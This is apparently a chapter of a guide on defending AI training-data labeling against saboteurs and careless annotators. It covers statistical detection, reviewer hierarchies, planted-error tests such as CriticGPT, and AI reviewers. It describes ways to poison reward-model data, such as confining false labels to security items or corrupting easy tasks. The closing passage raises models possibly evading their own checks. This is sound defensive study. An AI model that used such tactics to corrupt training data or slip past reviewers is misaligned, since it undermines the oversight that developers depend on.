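Suppose the project keeps its annotators long enough to check 589 items from each. The test flags nine of the ten malicious annotators, but it also flags 5% of the 190 honest ones, which is nine or ten people, so a flagged person is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. If only two annotators were malicious, the test would flag about two guilty people and ten innocent ones.

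Repeating the test on fresh items helps if the false alarms were bad luck. About eight saboteurs would fail both times, and probably no more than one honest annotator would. But this assumes that every honest annotator has the same error rate. If their true rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the first test flags about 40 honest annotators. A second would flag many of them again because they really do make more mistakes than average, and the test doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from sabotage.

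If ten such careful saboteurs went unidentified, they would together submit about 94 deliberately false labels with one label per item, which is within the project's target of 150. The danger is that they will aim those labels at one subject, such as computer security, where the limit is five. However, concentrated errors are also easier to recognize.

### Patterns that say more than an error rate

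With three labels per item, each annotator receives 450 items, including about 15 security comparisons. If a saboteur lies on all 15 and has an honest error rate of 20% on the rest, their overall error rate is still below 23%. But an honest annotator with a 20% error rate has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting ten or more of the security items wrong, so sabotage confined to one subject is easier to detect when that subject is checked separately.

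The project should choose its sensitive subjects before looking at the results. If it searches 20 subjects for every annotator, there is about a 35% chance that at least one honest annotator will show a pattern this extreme in some subject.

Ignorance is another possible explanation. Someone who knows nothing about security and guesses has about a 15% chance of getting ten or more of the 15 wrong, but only a 1 in 33,000 chance of getting all 15 wrong. Someone who is wrong far more than half the time on two-way comparisons either knows the right answers or consistently follows a mistaken rule, such as always choosing the friendlier explanation.

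Suppose 25 of a person's 30 errors favor the same company's products. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 25 or more favoring the company would be about 1 in 6,000. Random slips are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the person may be an honest annotator who likes the company. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) found four people in a tweet-labeling job who were accurate on tweets with one sentiment but not the other. It attributed this to sentiment being partly subjective, not to malice. The project should therefore check whether other people's errors on similar items lean the same way.

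**Clear items.** If the careful saboteur spreads lies evenly, a project can detect them by checking 164 clear items, compared with 767 contested ones, because honest annotators make fewer mistakes on clear items. A saboteur who expects this check will lie only on contested items. Errors on clear items can also come from carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who twice scored a reply in which the AI had only repeated the user's message, giving it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The 47 suggests careless reading.

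Showing people some items twice helps to identify carelessness, because a careless annotator will often change their answer. It probably won't distinguish a saboteur with a plan from an honest person with a settled opinion, since both are likely to repeat their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and say that a reliable estimate takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. In the example, 15 repeats per person would add 3,000 labels, or $6,000.

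A project can detect two colluding annotators by counting the items they both get wrong. Two honest annotators who work independently are both wrong on about 4.8% of the items they share. Two colluders who lie on the same 6.25% of items are both wrong on about 10.7%. If the project gives both people the same 158 items, it can detect collusion as reliably as it can detect a single saboteur using 589 items. Before accusing them, it has to rule out innocent causes, such as a shared chatbot or an ambiguous instruction.

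### Scoring people by their disagreements

A project can also look for suspicious annotators without knowing any correct answers. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) proposed a method that makes no assumption about how malicious workers choose their labels. The same researchers developed it further in a 2017 paper.

The method ignores items on which everyone agrees. On every other item, the workers who chose the same label split one penalty point equally. If two workers choose A and one chooses B, the one who chose B gets a full point and the other two get half a point each. A worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed items they labeled, and a high score is suspicious.

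In the example with three labels per item, an honest annotator would average 0.67, the careful saboteur 0.69, and someone who always lies 0.84. Each person labels about 200 disputed items, so chance alone moves an honest annotator's average by about 0.016 in either direction. The method therefore finds blatant liars but, like a test of error rates, has difficulty detecting careful ones.

Colluders can also make honest people's scores worse than their own. Suppose five people label each item, and three colluders give the same false label on 300 items. For each of those items, each colluder gets a third of a point, while the two honest people who disagree with them get half a point each.

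A second version of the method prevents this by giving the whole point to one member of each side instead of dividing it. It chooses these people to spread the total as evenly as possible, and each worker's score is the sum of their points. The colluders' side has 300 points and only three people, so each gets 100. The honest side can spread its 300 points over as many as 190 people, who get one or two each.

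Jagabathula and colleagues proved a guarantee for the version that divides the points, but only against adversaries who give the same answer to every item. For honest workers to receive lower penalties on average, the honest share of the workforce multiplied by their average accuracy must exceed one half. The example project meets this condition (0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76), but a pool of ten specialists with four colluders would not (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). Honest workers must also outnumber the adversaries by a wider margin if the adversaries' fixed answer is usually correct. A project can avoid this problem by shuffling which answer appears first, so that always choosing the first is right only half the time.

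As the workforce and the number of labels per worker grow, the method catches nearly all adversaries of this kind and clears honest workers whose accuracy is at least average. It can still classify the least accurate honest workers as adversaries.

No scoring method can catch every colluder from labels alone. For example, if one honest worker and one adversary label the same items, and the adversary always gives the opposite answer, there is no way to tell from the labels who is lying. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* separates annotators into two groups by how often each pair agrees, but it needs either one trusted annotator or an honest majority to identify the honest group. It then combines the suspected group's labels into a single vote instead of discarding them, which does less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

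Jagabathula and colleagues also calculated the worst damage that colluders could do if they saw every honest label and could label any item. The calculation assumes the second version of their penalties, combined with a voting rule that accepts the label from the side whose chosen member has fewer points. For 30,000 items shared evenly among 190 honest annotators who never make mistakes, their formulas imply that ten colluders could corrupt at least about 700 items and at most about 3,200. Even the lower figure is far above the target of 150, so a project that scores its annotators still needs to assign items at random and keep labels secret.

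On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers raised accuracy by an average of 9.8% across six ways of combining labels, and by 3.7% for simple majority voting. These figures use the number of removals that worked best, which a project can't choose as well without knowing the correct answers. Across all the numbers of removals tried, accuracy stayed the same or improved in about two-thirds of cases.

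The 2014 simulations had 100 workers, about 30 of them adversaries, and honest workers always answered correctly. Among the 15 workers with the highest penalties, the share who were adversaries ranged from 59% to 93%, depending on how the adversaries behaved. In the worst case, removing those 15 would have removed about six honest workers. The example project has only ten malicious annotators, so removing 15 people would remove at least five honest ones even if the scores were perfect.

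### What removing dissenters does to the data

Removing honest annotators also changes the overall judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this with PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers first had three AI models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the classifications on which all three agreed. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated

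variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means these ratings vary as much as ratings of randomly chosen prompts. The researchers then divided the annotators at the median.

The more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful. The researchers also simulated votes by five annotators per prompt, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with votes drawn from everyone, the majority changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

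A high ratio does not necessarily mean a high error rate, because a theme can include both mild and serious requests. An annotator who carefully distinguishes between them may look less reliable than one who rates them all as very harmful. But some of the inconsistency is hard to defend. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Anyone who saw only the 0 might suspect sabotage.

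The annotators' ratios varied continuously, with no separate groups of good and bad raters, so there is no natural cutoff for removing people. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained very little of the variation. Removing the less consistent half would teach a model a stricter standard of harm than the whole group holds, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether that would improve a reward model. The check would also miss a saboteur who rated consistently.

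Coyne argues that removing annotators for disagreement makes sense when their job is to apply the designers' standards. For example, OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT generally favored applicants who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. A project that wants the public's views can still act on evidence that annotators coordinated or that someone bought their opinions, but holding a minority view isn't evidence of either.

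### What to do after a flag

The project can replace an annotator's 150 labels for $300, so moderate suspicion is reason enough to stop using them. Dismissing the annotator for sabotage requires much stronger evidence, because an innocent person could lose their income.

The project should first hold all the person's work it hasn't yet accepted. It should keep them off sensitive subjects but let them continue with ordinary items at their usual pay. This limits the harm to an innocent annotator and avoids alerting a guilty one, who might warn others.

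Next, trusted people relabel part of the work without seeing the original labels. In the example, they could relabel 50 of the person's 150 items, including everything on the subject that raised suspicion and a random sample of the rest. The relabelers shouldn't know whom the project suspects, so the system should mix in items from other annotators. These can come from the ordinary audit, so they needn't cost extra.

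Suppose the project chooses all 50 items at random and fails anyone who makes 16 or more errors. An honest annotator with a 20% error rate fails 3% of the time, and someone with a 40% error rate fails 90% of the time, but the careful saboteur fails only 16% of the time. A pass therefore doesn't clear someone whose errors all concern one subject, and the project should judge the items on that subject separately.

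If the person fails, the project relabels all their work, including items it had already accepted. At $4 per item, the sample costs $200 and the remaining 100 items cost $400. For 19 flagged people, the samples cost $3,800. If nine of them fail, relabeling the rest of their work costs another $3,600. The total of $7,400 is about 12% of the original $60,000 labeling budget.

With three labels per item, relabeling all 450 of a person's items would cost $1,800. But the person's vote decided the result only where the other two annotators disagreed, which would be about 137 items, and checking just those would cost about $550. This shortcut is unsafe if the project team suspects a group of annotators, because two colluders on the same item agree with each other.

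The project must also find out which training runs used the labels, which it can do only if it recorded the exact version of the data behind each run. It can then train one reward model with the person's labels and one without, and compare the two on the affected subject. For DPO, it must compare the finished language models instead. If the difference is serious, the project should retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on those labels.

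Before dismissing an annotator, the project should show them some of the disputed items and ask them to explain their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing individual cases before excluding people. The annotator may point out an ambiguous instruction or a mistake by the auditor. Someone who wasn't involved in the flag should decide whether the explanation is plausible. A saboteur can invent a good excuse, so the project may still keep the person off sensitive subjects without accusing them. If the explanation reveals a faulty instruction, the project needs to check everyone's labels on those items and restore any work it wrongly discarded.

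## Setting up reviewer tiers

Voting doesn't work for demonstrations and long pieces of code, so a project that buys them needs reviewers.

### When to review instead of repeating

Cost is another reason to review long work rather than repeat it. Suppose an expert who earns $45 an hour takes three hours to write a demonstration, and a reviewer on the same pay takes one hour to check it. One demonstration and one review cost $180, while three demonstrations cost $405 and someone would still have to choose between them. For the example project's comparisons, repetition is cheaper, because another label costs $2 and a review costs $4.

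Long tasks are now common. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a project at Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred contractors wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

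In this arrangement, the same person writes the answer and the list of criteria for judging it. A saboteur who writes the password code could leave password storage off the list, and a reviewer who relied on the list would approve the answer. To prevent this, someone else could write the list, or add to it before seeing the answer.

Comparisons that need specialists fall in between, because two colluders in a small pool can control the labels on many items. A project with only ten security experts may do better to have one expert label each item and a trusted specialist review it.

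### Tiers and powers

A typical project has four tiers. Annotators do the work, reviewers check it, and senior reviewers check the reviewers and settle disputes. The client (the company that ordered the data) can then check a sample of what it receives. Labeling companies may add their own employees above the contractors. Scale AI's job posting *AI Training Consultant* lists auditing data and coaching contributors among the duties.

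Reviewers can have up to five powers over an annotator's work, each with a drawback.

| Power | Use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Lets finished work into the dataset | Flaws that the reviewer overlooks get in too |
| Return | Makes the annotator fix the work and learn from it | Takes time, and teaches a saboteur what reviewers notice |
| Edit | Fixes a small flaw at once | The reviewer's own changes need checking |
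| Score | Builds a record for deciding pay and promotion | Annotators may try to please the reviewer instead of following the instructions |
| Remove | Stops a person from doing more damage | An innocent person may lose their income |

No single reviewer needs all five permissions. Ordinary reviewers can approve, return and score work, while the company's own staff should decide on removal. If reviewers can also edit, the system should save both versions and send substantial edits to a second reviewer, so that reviewers don't approve their own changes.

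### How Argonaut organized its reviewers

*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-documented example from outside AI training, a system that turned restaurant menus and other price lists from small businesses' websites into structured data. In almost three years, it processed more than 1.3 million tasks with over half a million hours of human work. Software extracted what it could, and a worker corrected the result, usually in less than an hour but sometimes in up to three.

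Argonaut had about 300 workers in three levels. Entry-level workers made up 78%, reviewers 12% and top-tier reviewers 10%. With the same proportions, the example project's 200 annotators would need about 31 reviewers and 26 top-tier reviewers. Reviewers could edit a task, comment on it, or reject it and send it back. Top-tier reviewers mostly checked other reviewers. The company chose a manager from the best reviewers. The manager answered questions, sent each worker feedback at least once a month and recommended promotions and demotions. Only the company could hire people or end their contracts.

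New workers studied a guide for several days and had to pass a quiz. For the next four weeks, reviewers checked every task these workers completed. After that, workers received less review as their output improved.

The system promoted people according to their measured quality and speed. It gave each reviewed task an error score:

lines that the reviewer changed / all lines in the task

It ranked workers on quality by the score that a quarter of their recent tasks exceeded, so a few very good tasks couldn't offset many poor ones. It then combined this ranking with one for speed. Reviewers sometimes reworded workers' explanatory comments, which made good work look faulty. Leaving comments out of the calculation raised the score's accuracy by nearly 5%.

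Argonaut could not review every task. It used an average of 1.56 workers per task, including the person who did the original work, or 56 reviews for every 100 tasks. Some tasks got two reviews and others none.

A statistical model called TaskGrader chose which tasks to review. It predicted each task's error score from information such as how long the work took, how much the worker edited, and how well the worker had done on earlier tasks. Every few hours, the system used the predictions for several thousand recent tasks to reset the cutoff for review, so that the number of reviews would stay within the budget.

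It also chose some tasks at random. If the budget covered 30% of tasks, for example, the model would select 25% and the system would draw another 5% at random. Later versions of the model were trained only on the random reviews, because the tasks the model selected contained more errors than usual.

A saboteur could exploit this kind of selection. In the 30% example, someone whose tasks were never flagged by the model would face about a 7% chance of review per task. Details of the task, such as the time it took, also predicted errors better than the worker's record did. In a blog post also called *Argonaut*, Adam Marcus, one of the researchers, explained that once a company has long-term relationships with its workers, a task's difficulty matters more than who does it. A saboteur could therefore do the hard tasks honestly and corrupt the easy ones.

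Counting changed lines is also a poor measure of sabotage. If one line in a 100-line program makes it store passwords as plain text, a reviewer who fixes that line changes only 1% of the program. Under Argonaut's scoring, this would have counted as good work, since 62% of its tasks had error scores below 2.5%. A labeling project should have reviewers record how serious each error is as well as how much they changed.

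### How well Argonaut's reviews worked

Haas and colleagues compared their method, which uses the model to choose tasks for review, with random spot checks. At the smallest budget they tested, 20 reviews per 100 tasks, their method gave about one reviewed task in seven a second review and caught 118% more errors. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, because there was less to gain from choosing well. The last two columns of the table give the results as a share of the errors that one review of every task would catch.

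| Reviews per 100 tasks | Improvement over random checks | Errors caught by random checks | Errors caught by Argonaut's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 118% | 20% | 44% |
| 40 | 53.6% | 40% | 61% |
| 60 | 35.3% | 60% | 81% |
| 80 | 21.4% | 80% | 97% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 100% | 116% |

The final figure exceeds 100% because the method reviews some tasks twice and skips others. At the smallest budget, even the improved method misses more than half of the errors that a full round of review would catch. Haas, Greenstein and colleagues (2013) reported in *Reducing Error in Context-Sensitive Crowdsourced Tasks* that an earlier, less effective version caught 23% more errors within the review budget of the time. They had not compared the hierarchy with other ways of organizing the work.

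These figures count every change by a reviewer as a corrected error. To test that assumption, two of the researchers examined tasks in which the first reviewer had changed more than 5% of the lines. They saw the versions from before and after review in random order, without knowing which was which. Of 71 usable tasks, they judged the reviewed version better in 71.8%, worse in 9.9% and not noticeably different in the rest. They agreed on 21 of the 23 usable tasks that both examined.

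Most of the 71 substantial edits therefore helped, but seven did harm. With so few tasks, the true rate of harmful edits could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. The test doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed, because it included only tasks they had changed.

The tasks that changed most in second reviews were mostly not the ones that changed most in first reviews. Among 39,180 tasks with two reviews, the 20% that changed most in the first review and the 20% that changed most in the second overlapped by about 25%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The second reviewers may have been more skilled, or the first may have lost concentration. Some second reviewers may also have changed work that was already acceptable. The blind test does not rule this out because it covered only first reviews.

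All these results concern ordinary errors. Argonaut had no statistical spam detection. Haas and colleagues write that the prospect of promotion, the manager's feedback and long relationships with workers kept malicious people out of the hierarchy, but they offer no test of this. A patient attacker could earn promotion by doing good work.

Many labeling projects are also too short to copy Argonaut, where more than half of the workers had stayed for at least two and a half years. A contractor whom 科技迷M calls Katya had worked on the Mercor project for two days when it was paused, and the company canceled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her another project, which held its introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A project that lasts a few days has no time for a four-week trial, but its managers can review all of the workers' output or choose reviewers with a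 good record elsewhere. *Our commitment to contributors* describes a similar scheme at Scale AI, which gives consistently reliable contributors access to priority projects.

### Reviewers who look for AI-written work

According to internal documents that Cox obtained in September 2026, reviewers on OpenAI projects who suspect an annotator of submitting AI-written work are instructed to judge the overall pattern of the work rather than rely on a single clue. Signs of AI use include repetitive words, typical AI punctuation such as too many dashes, and very fast work.

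The reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the instructions describe these tools as unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even to correct grammar or translate comments. This keeps their reviews independent of any chatbot the annotator used.

Reviewers also must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, because "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." The reasoning is sound, but such secrets are hard to keep among thousands of contractors, and this one reached a journalist. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether the text is AI-written, which spreads knowledge of the signs and lets one person's opinion influence another's.

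Keeping the clues secret also makes it harder for an innocent person to answer an accusation, because they can't explain that they write quickly or like dashes. A project can still ask how the person produced the disputed work without revealing the clues.

One contractor told Cox that AI use was "pretty much the one thing" that led to quick dismissal, and that many people had been caught. Another, who admitted using AI, shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

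These rules address annotators who avoid work. A saboteur who reads two answers and picks the worse one may still write their own explanation at a normal speed and show none of these signs. A reviewer can catch this only by judging the answers directly.

### Scale AI's program for Google

Reviewers can't compensate for weak checks at every other stage. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale AI ran Bulba Experts, a program in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI. Contributors flooded the program with spam and often still got paid, Sam Blum reported in *Exclusive: Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* (the magazine Inc., 2025), based on internal documents and interviews with former workers.

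In Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, a former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work told Inc. that the company ran no background checks and did not verify the degrees that clients required. The manager also said there were too few people to track down the spammers, and that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. Some people the company caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes another former worker from the Inc. article, who said the program had "no authentication at the beginning".

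If these accounts are right, the project failed first at entry, then at review, assignment and removal. Reviewers would struggle to keep up with so many spammers. If 800 spammers each submit 20 items a day and ten reviewers can each check 100, fifteen of every sixteen items go unchecked. A project in this position should hold unreviewed work and stop assigning more until the reviewers catch up.

Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The safeguards could have worked even if spammers got paid, because Scale could have discarded their work after paying for it. The published evidence doesn't establish how much spam, if any, reached Google's models. A client can test such assurances by auditing the data it receives.

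The company's responses to the spam were crude. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest people and still missed anyone who hid their location with a VPN. The company also advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, an AI detector. The OpenAI project's instructions now forbid such detectors.

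Stricter identity checks help, but people can get around them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Someone in Kenya can join Scale AI's Outlier platform by borrowing the identity documents and phone number of a person in Spain and connecting through a Spanish internet address. Checking documents only at registration doesn't show who does the work later.

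A project must also protect its instructions. Scale AI managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Anyone with the link could open the files, and some were editable. If a saboteur changed the instructions, honest reviewers would enforce the false instructions on everyone.

### Choosing how reviewers work

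**Review all or some.** If reviewers check a random share r of the items and catch a share c of the false labels they see, the share of false labels that survives is

1 − rc

The example project needs to stop nine out of ten false labels, so rc must be at least 0.9. Even with perfect reviewers, the project must review at least 90% of the items. If reviewers catch only half of the false labels they see, one review of every item still leaves 750 of the colluding group's 1,500 false labels. Getting below 150 would take four independent reviews of every item.

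Reviewing only some comparisons can work if a bad result leads the project to check or discard the rest of that annotator's work, as in an audit. Demonstrations are fewer and each can do more harm, so a project should review all of them if it can. It should also send the most sensitive ones, and a random sample of the rest, to a second reviewer.

Extra reviews also reduce privacy when the data comes from real users, because each additional reviewer is another stranger who may read their personal information. The conversations that contractors rate for OpenAI sometimes contain sensitive personal details. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that some gets through.

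**Whether to show the annotator's identity and label.** A reviewer who knows who the annotator is may go easy on a friend or put too much trust in someone with a good reputation. But a reviewer who sees only isolated items can't notice a pattern across one person's work. A project can guard against both problems by replacing names with temporary codes and showing several items by the same person together. Feedback can go through the platform, so the reviewer and the annotator never need to contact each other.

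For comparisons, the reviewer should choose an answer before seeing the annotator's label, as in a blind audit. This isn't possible for a demonstration, because the reviewer is checking the answer itself. Instead, the reviewer can read the prompt before the answer and write down what a good answer must do and which mistakes would be dangerous. For the password code, these notes would include how the program should store passwords, so the reviewer would know to check that. Argonaut did not test the effect of hiding names or answers.

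**Hourly or per-item pay.** Argonaut paid entry-level workers a fixed amount per task based on its difficulty, and paid reviewers by the hour so that they would take the time to give useful feedback. The example project's $4 per review rewards speed instead. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each item earns $24 an hour, while one who approves an item every minute earns $240. Paying extra for each error found would give reviewers a reason to reject good work.

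Annotators on piece rates have the same reason to hurry, so their pay should depend on whether their work passes review. Argonaut also let the best tenth of workers work up to 45 hours a week, the next quarter up to 35, and the worst only 10. This reduced the damage from poor workers without dismissing them. Reviewers paid by the hour can approve work without reading it and still collect their wage, which is one reason to test them with planted errors.

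## Measuring how often reviewers catch planted errors

The blind test of Argonaut's reviews did not show how many errors the reviewers had missed. Measuring that requires knowing where the errors are, so a project can plant wrong labels or flawed answers and count how many the reviewers catch. The measured catch rate can then replace the rate of one half assumed so far.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

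OpenAI ran the published test that comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch sabotage. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors could consult a critic, a language model that points out mistakes. They were supposed to check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

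A second person from the same pool, which OpenAI also used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of most of the code. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. They could also decline tasks, but declined only 4%. The median review took about 50 minutes.

The reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model the researchers trained as a critic. The paper shows the catch rates in a bar chart but doesn't give the values. In another comparison, on naturally occurring bugs in model-written code that a person had already noticed, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

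Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. These reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted comments and less often added them.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the reviewers' poor results, in order of importance. People working alone made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some bugs were very hard to spot. A project can address the first problem by requiring reviewers to answer specific questions about each piece of work.

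In some ways the test was easier than catching a real saboteur, because every answer contained a bug and the reviewers had plenty of time. A reviewer who is paid $4 per item and wants to earn $45 an hour can spend only about five minutes on each. But the planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than those people had caught in ordinary ChatGPT data, and a saboteur would presumably choose difficult ones too.

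### Serious problems in answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

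The 24% and 6% figures may describe different sets of answers, so they don't necessarily show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding problems. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had faulted, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. The researchers don't report what share the critic faulted. If it faulted a quarter of the answers, reviewers with critiques found problems in 6% of the whole set, the same as without critiques. If it faulted half, the critiques doubled the number of problems found. Some contractors may also have accepted complaints that were wrong.

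Even in the first case, the critic would be useful because reviewers could find the same number of bad answers with a quarter of the reviews. The 6% figure counts only how often a second person objected, and that person can miss the same flaw as the first.

### Security flaws in code review

When 30 hired web developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. The more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

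Many developers who miss a common vulnerability find it once someone tells them to look for it. This supports having reviewers list the dangerous mistakes, such as storing passwords in plain text, before they read an answer.

### When errors are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

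Trained people also miss more when what they're looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where it was common.

Label reviewers see honest mistakes all the time, but that may not keep them alert to sabotage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to adjust to the frequency of each kind of item separately. Five corrupted security labels among 30,000 would fall below both thresholds, however many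 careless mistakes surround them.

The effect may be weaker in labeling because it seems to depend on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 users of a medical labeling app judged whether pictures showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. When the app told them after each picture whether they were right, they missed a larger share of the cancers if 20% of the pictures showed cancer than if 50% did. Without this feedback, the difference disappeared. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* likewise found that experts and novices adjusted to how common these immature blood cells were only when they got feedback.

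Label reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so the rarity of errors may matter less when they answer one definite question about each item. Searching a long program for an unspecified flaw is more like searching a suitcase, so rarity may matter more there. All of these experiments used images, though, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for text or code.

Attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven experiments that tested remedies such as slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

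Planted errors might also help reviewers notice real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Mixing 50 extra trials that always contained a T into 250 ordinary ones helped the students find the Ts in the ordinary trials, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Planting only grammar mistakes therefore probably won't help reviewers notice insecure code.

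Many countries already require airports to do something similar, using software that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately tells screeners when they correctly detect one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training. It is less clear whether such tests work better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each image.

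### Looking at an entry or producing it again

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, compared inspection with independent repetition by randomly assigning 195 students to three ways of typing 30 data sheets into a computer. Some typed everything once, some typed it once and checked it by eye, and some typed it twice so they could correct any mismatches. Checking by eye left roughly 30 times as many errors as typing twice, and was not significantly better than not checking.

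The size of the gap varies between experiments. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) found that checking by eye left 14 times as many errors as the better methods, which included reading the data aloud.

In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, researchers deliberately made errors while entering 20 data sheets, then asked 412 students to find and correct the errors. Typing the data a second time was again the most accurate method, but it took longer. The remaining errors consistently occurred because students who found a mismatch sometimes made the two entries agree with each other instead of with the original sheet, which could introduce a new error. The researchers suggest giving mismatches to a new person.

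This supports having a reviewer choose between the two answers before seeing the annotator's label, so that the reviewer repeats the annotator's task instead of inspecting the result. If their choices differ, a third person should judge the prompt and answers directly instead of deciding which colleague sounds more convincing.

The advantage will be smaller for preference labels than for typed numbers. A data sheet shows the correct entry, but honest people often disagree about contested comparisons. Repetition should help most on clear items, where a mismatch usually means somebody made a mistake.

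### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read every item for much less than a person would charge, and boredom doesn't affect its reviewing. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had found that people noticed flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Both that study and the one by McAleese and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, so current models should catch more flaws.

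Many datasets now go through an AI check before any person sees them. For *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), a test set of industrial product data from Alibaba, five AI models extracted facts such as a valve's diameter from product images. Another model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, reviewed the results and removed 57,478 of 240,054 annotations (23.9%). The team then replaced some of the remaining values with verified ones. Experts then checked a random 10% of the products and reported a 96.7% pass rate.

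The pass rate shows that the finished data was fairly clean, but not what share of the errors the AI reviewer caught or how many good annotations it threw out. To calculate the catch rate, the team would have needed to know how many annotations were wrong at the start. They could have measured both figures by including planted errors and items known to be good.

A more basic problem is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the person or model that produced the work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as Codex, the company's coding tool. In tests on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Giving the reviewer less computing power also hurt its performance more on Codex's code.

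The gap may come from shared blind spots, or Codex's remaining bugs may be harder to find. In everyday use the gap looked modest. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's work and 53% of its comments on people's work. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether a model is learning to evade its own checks.

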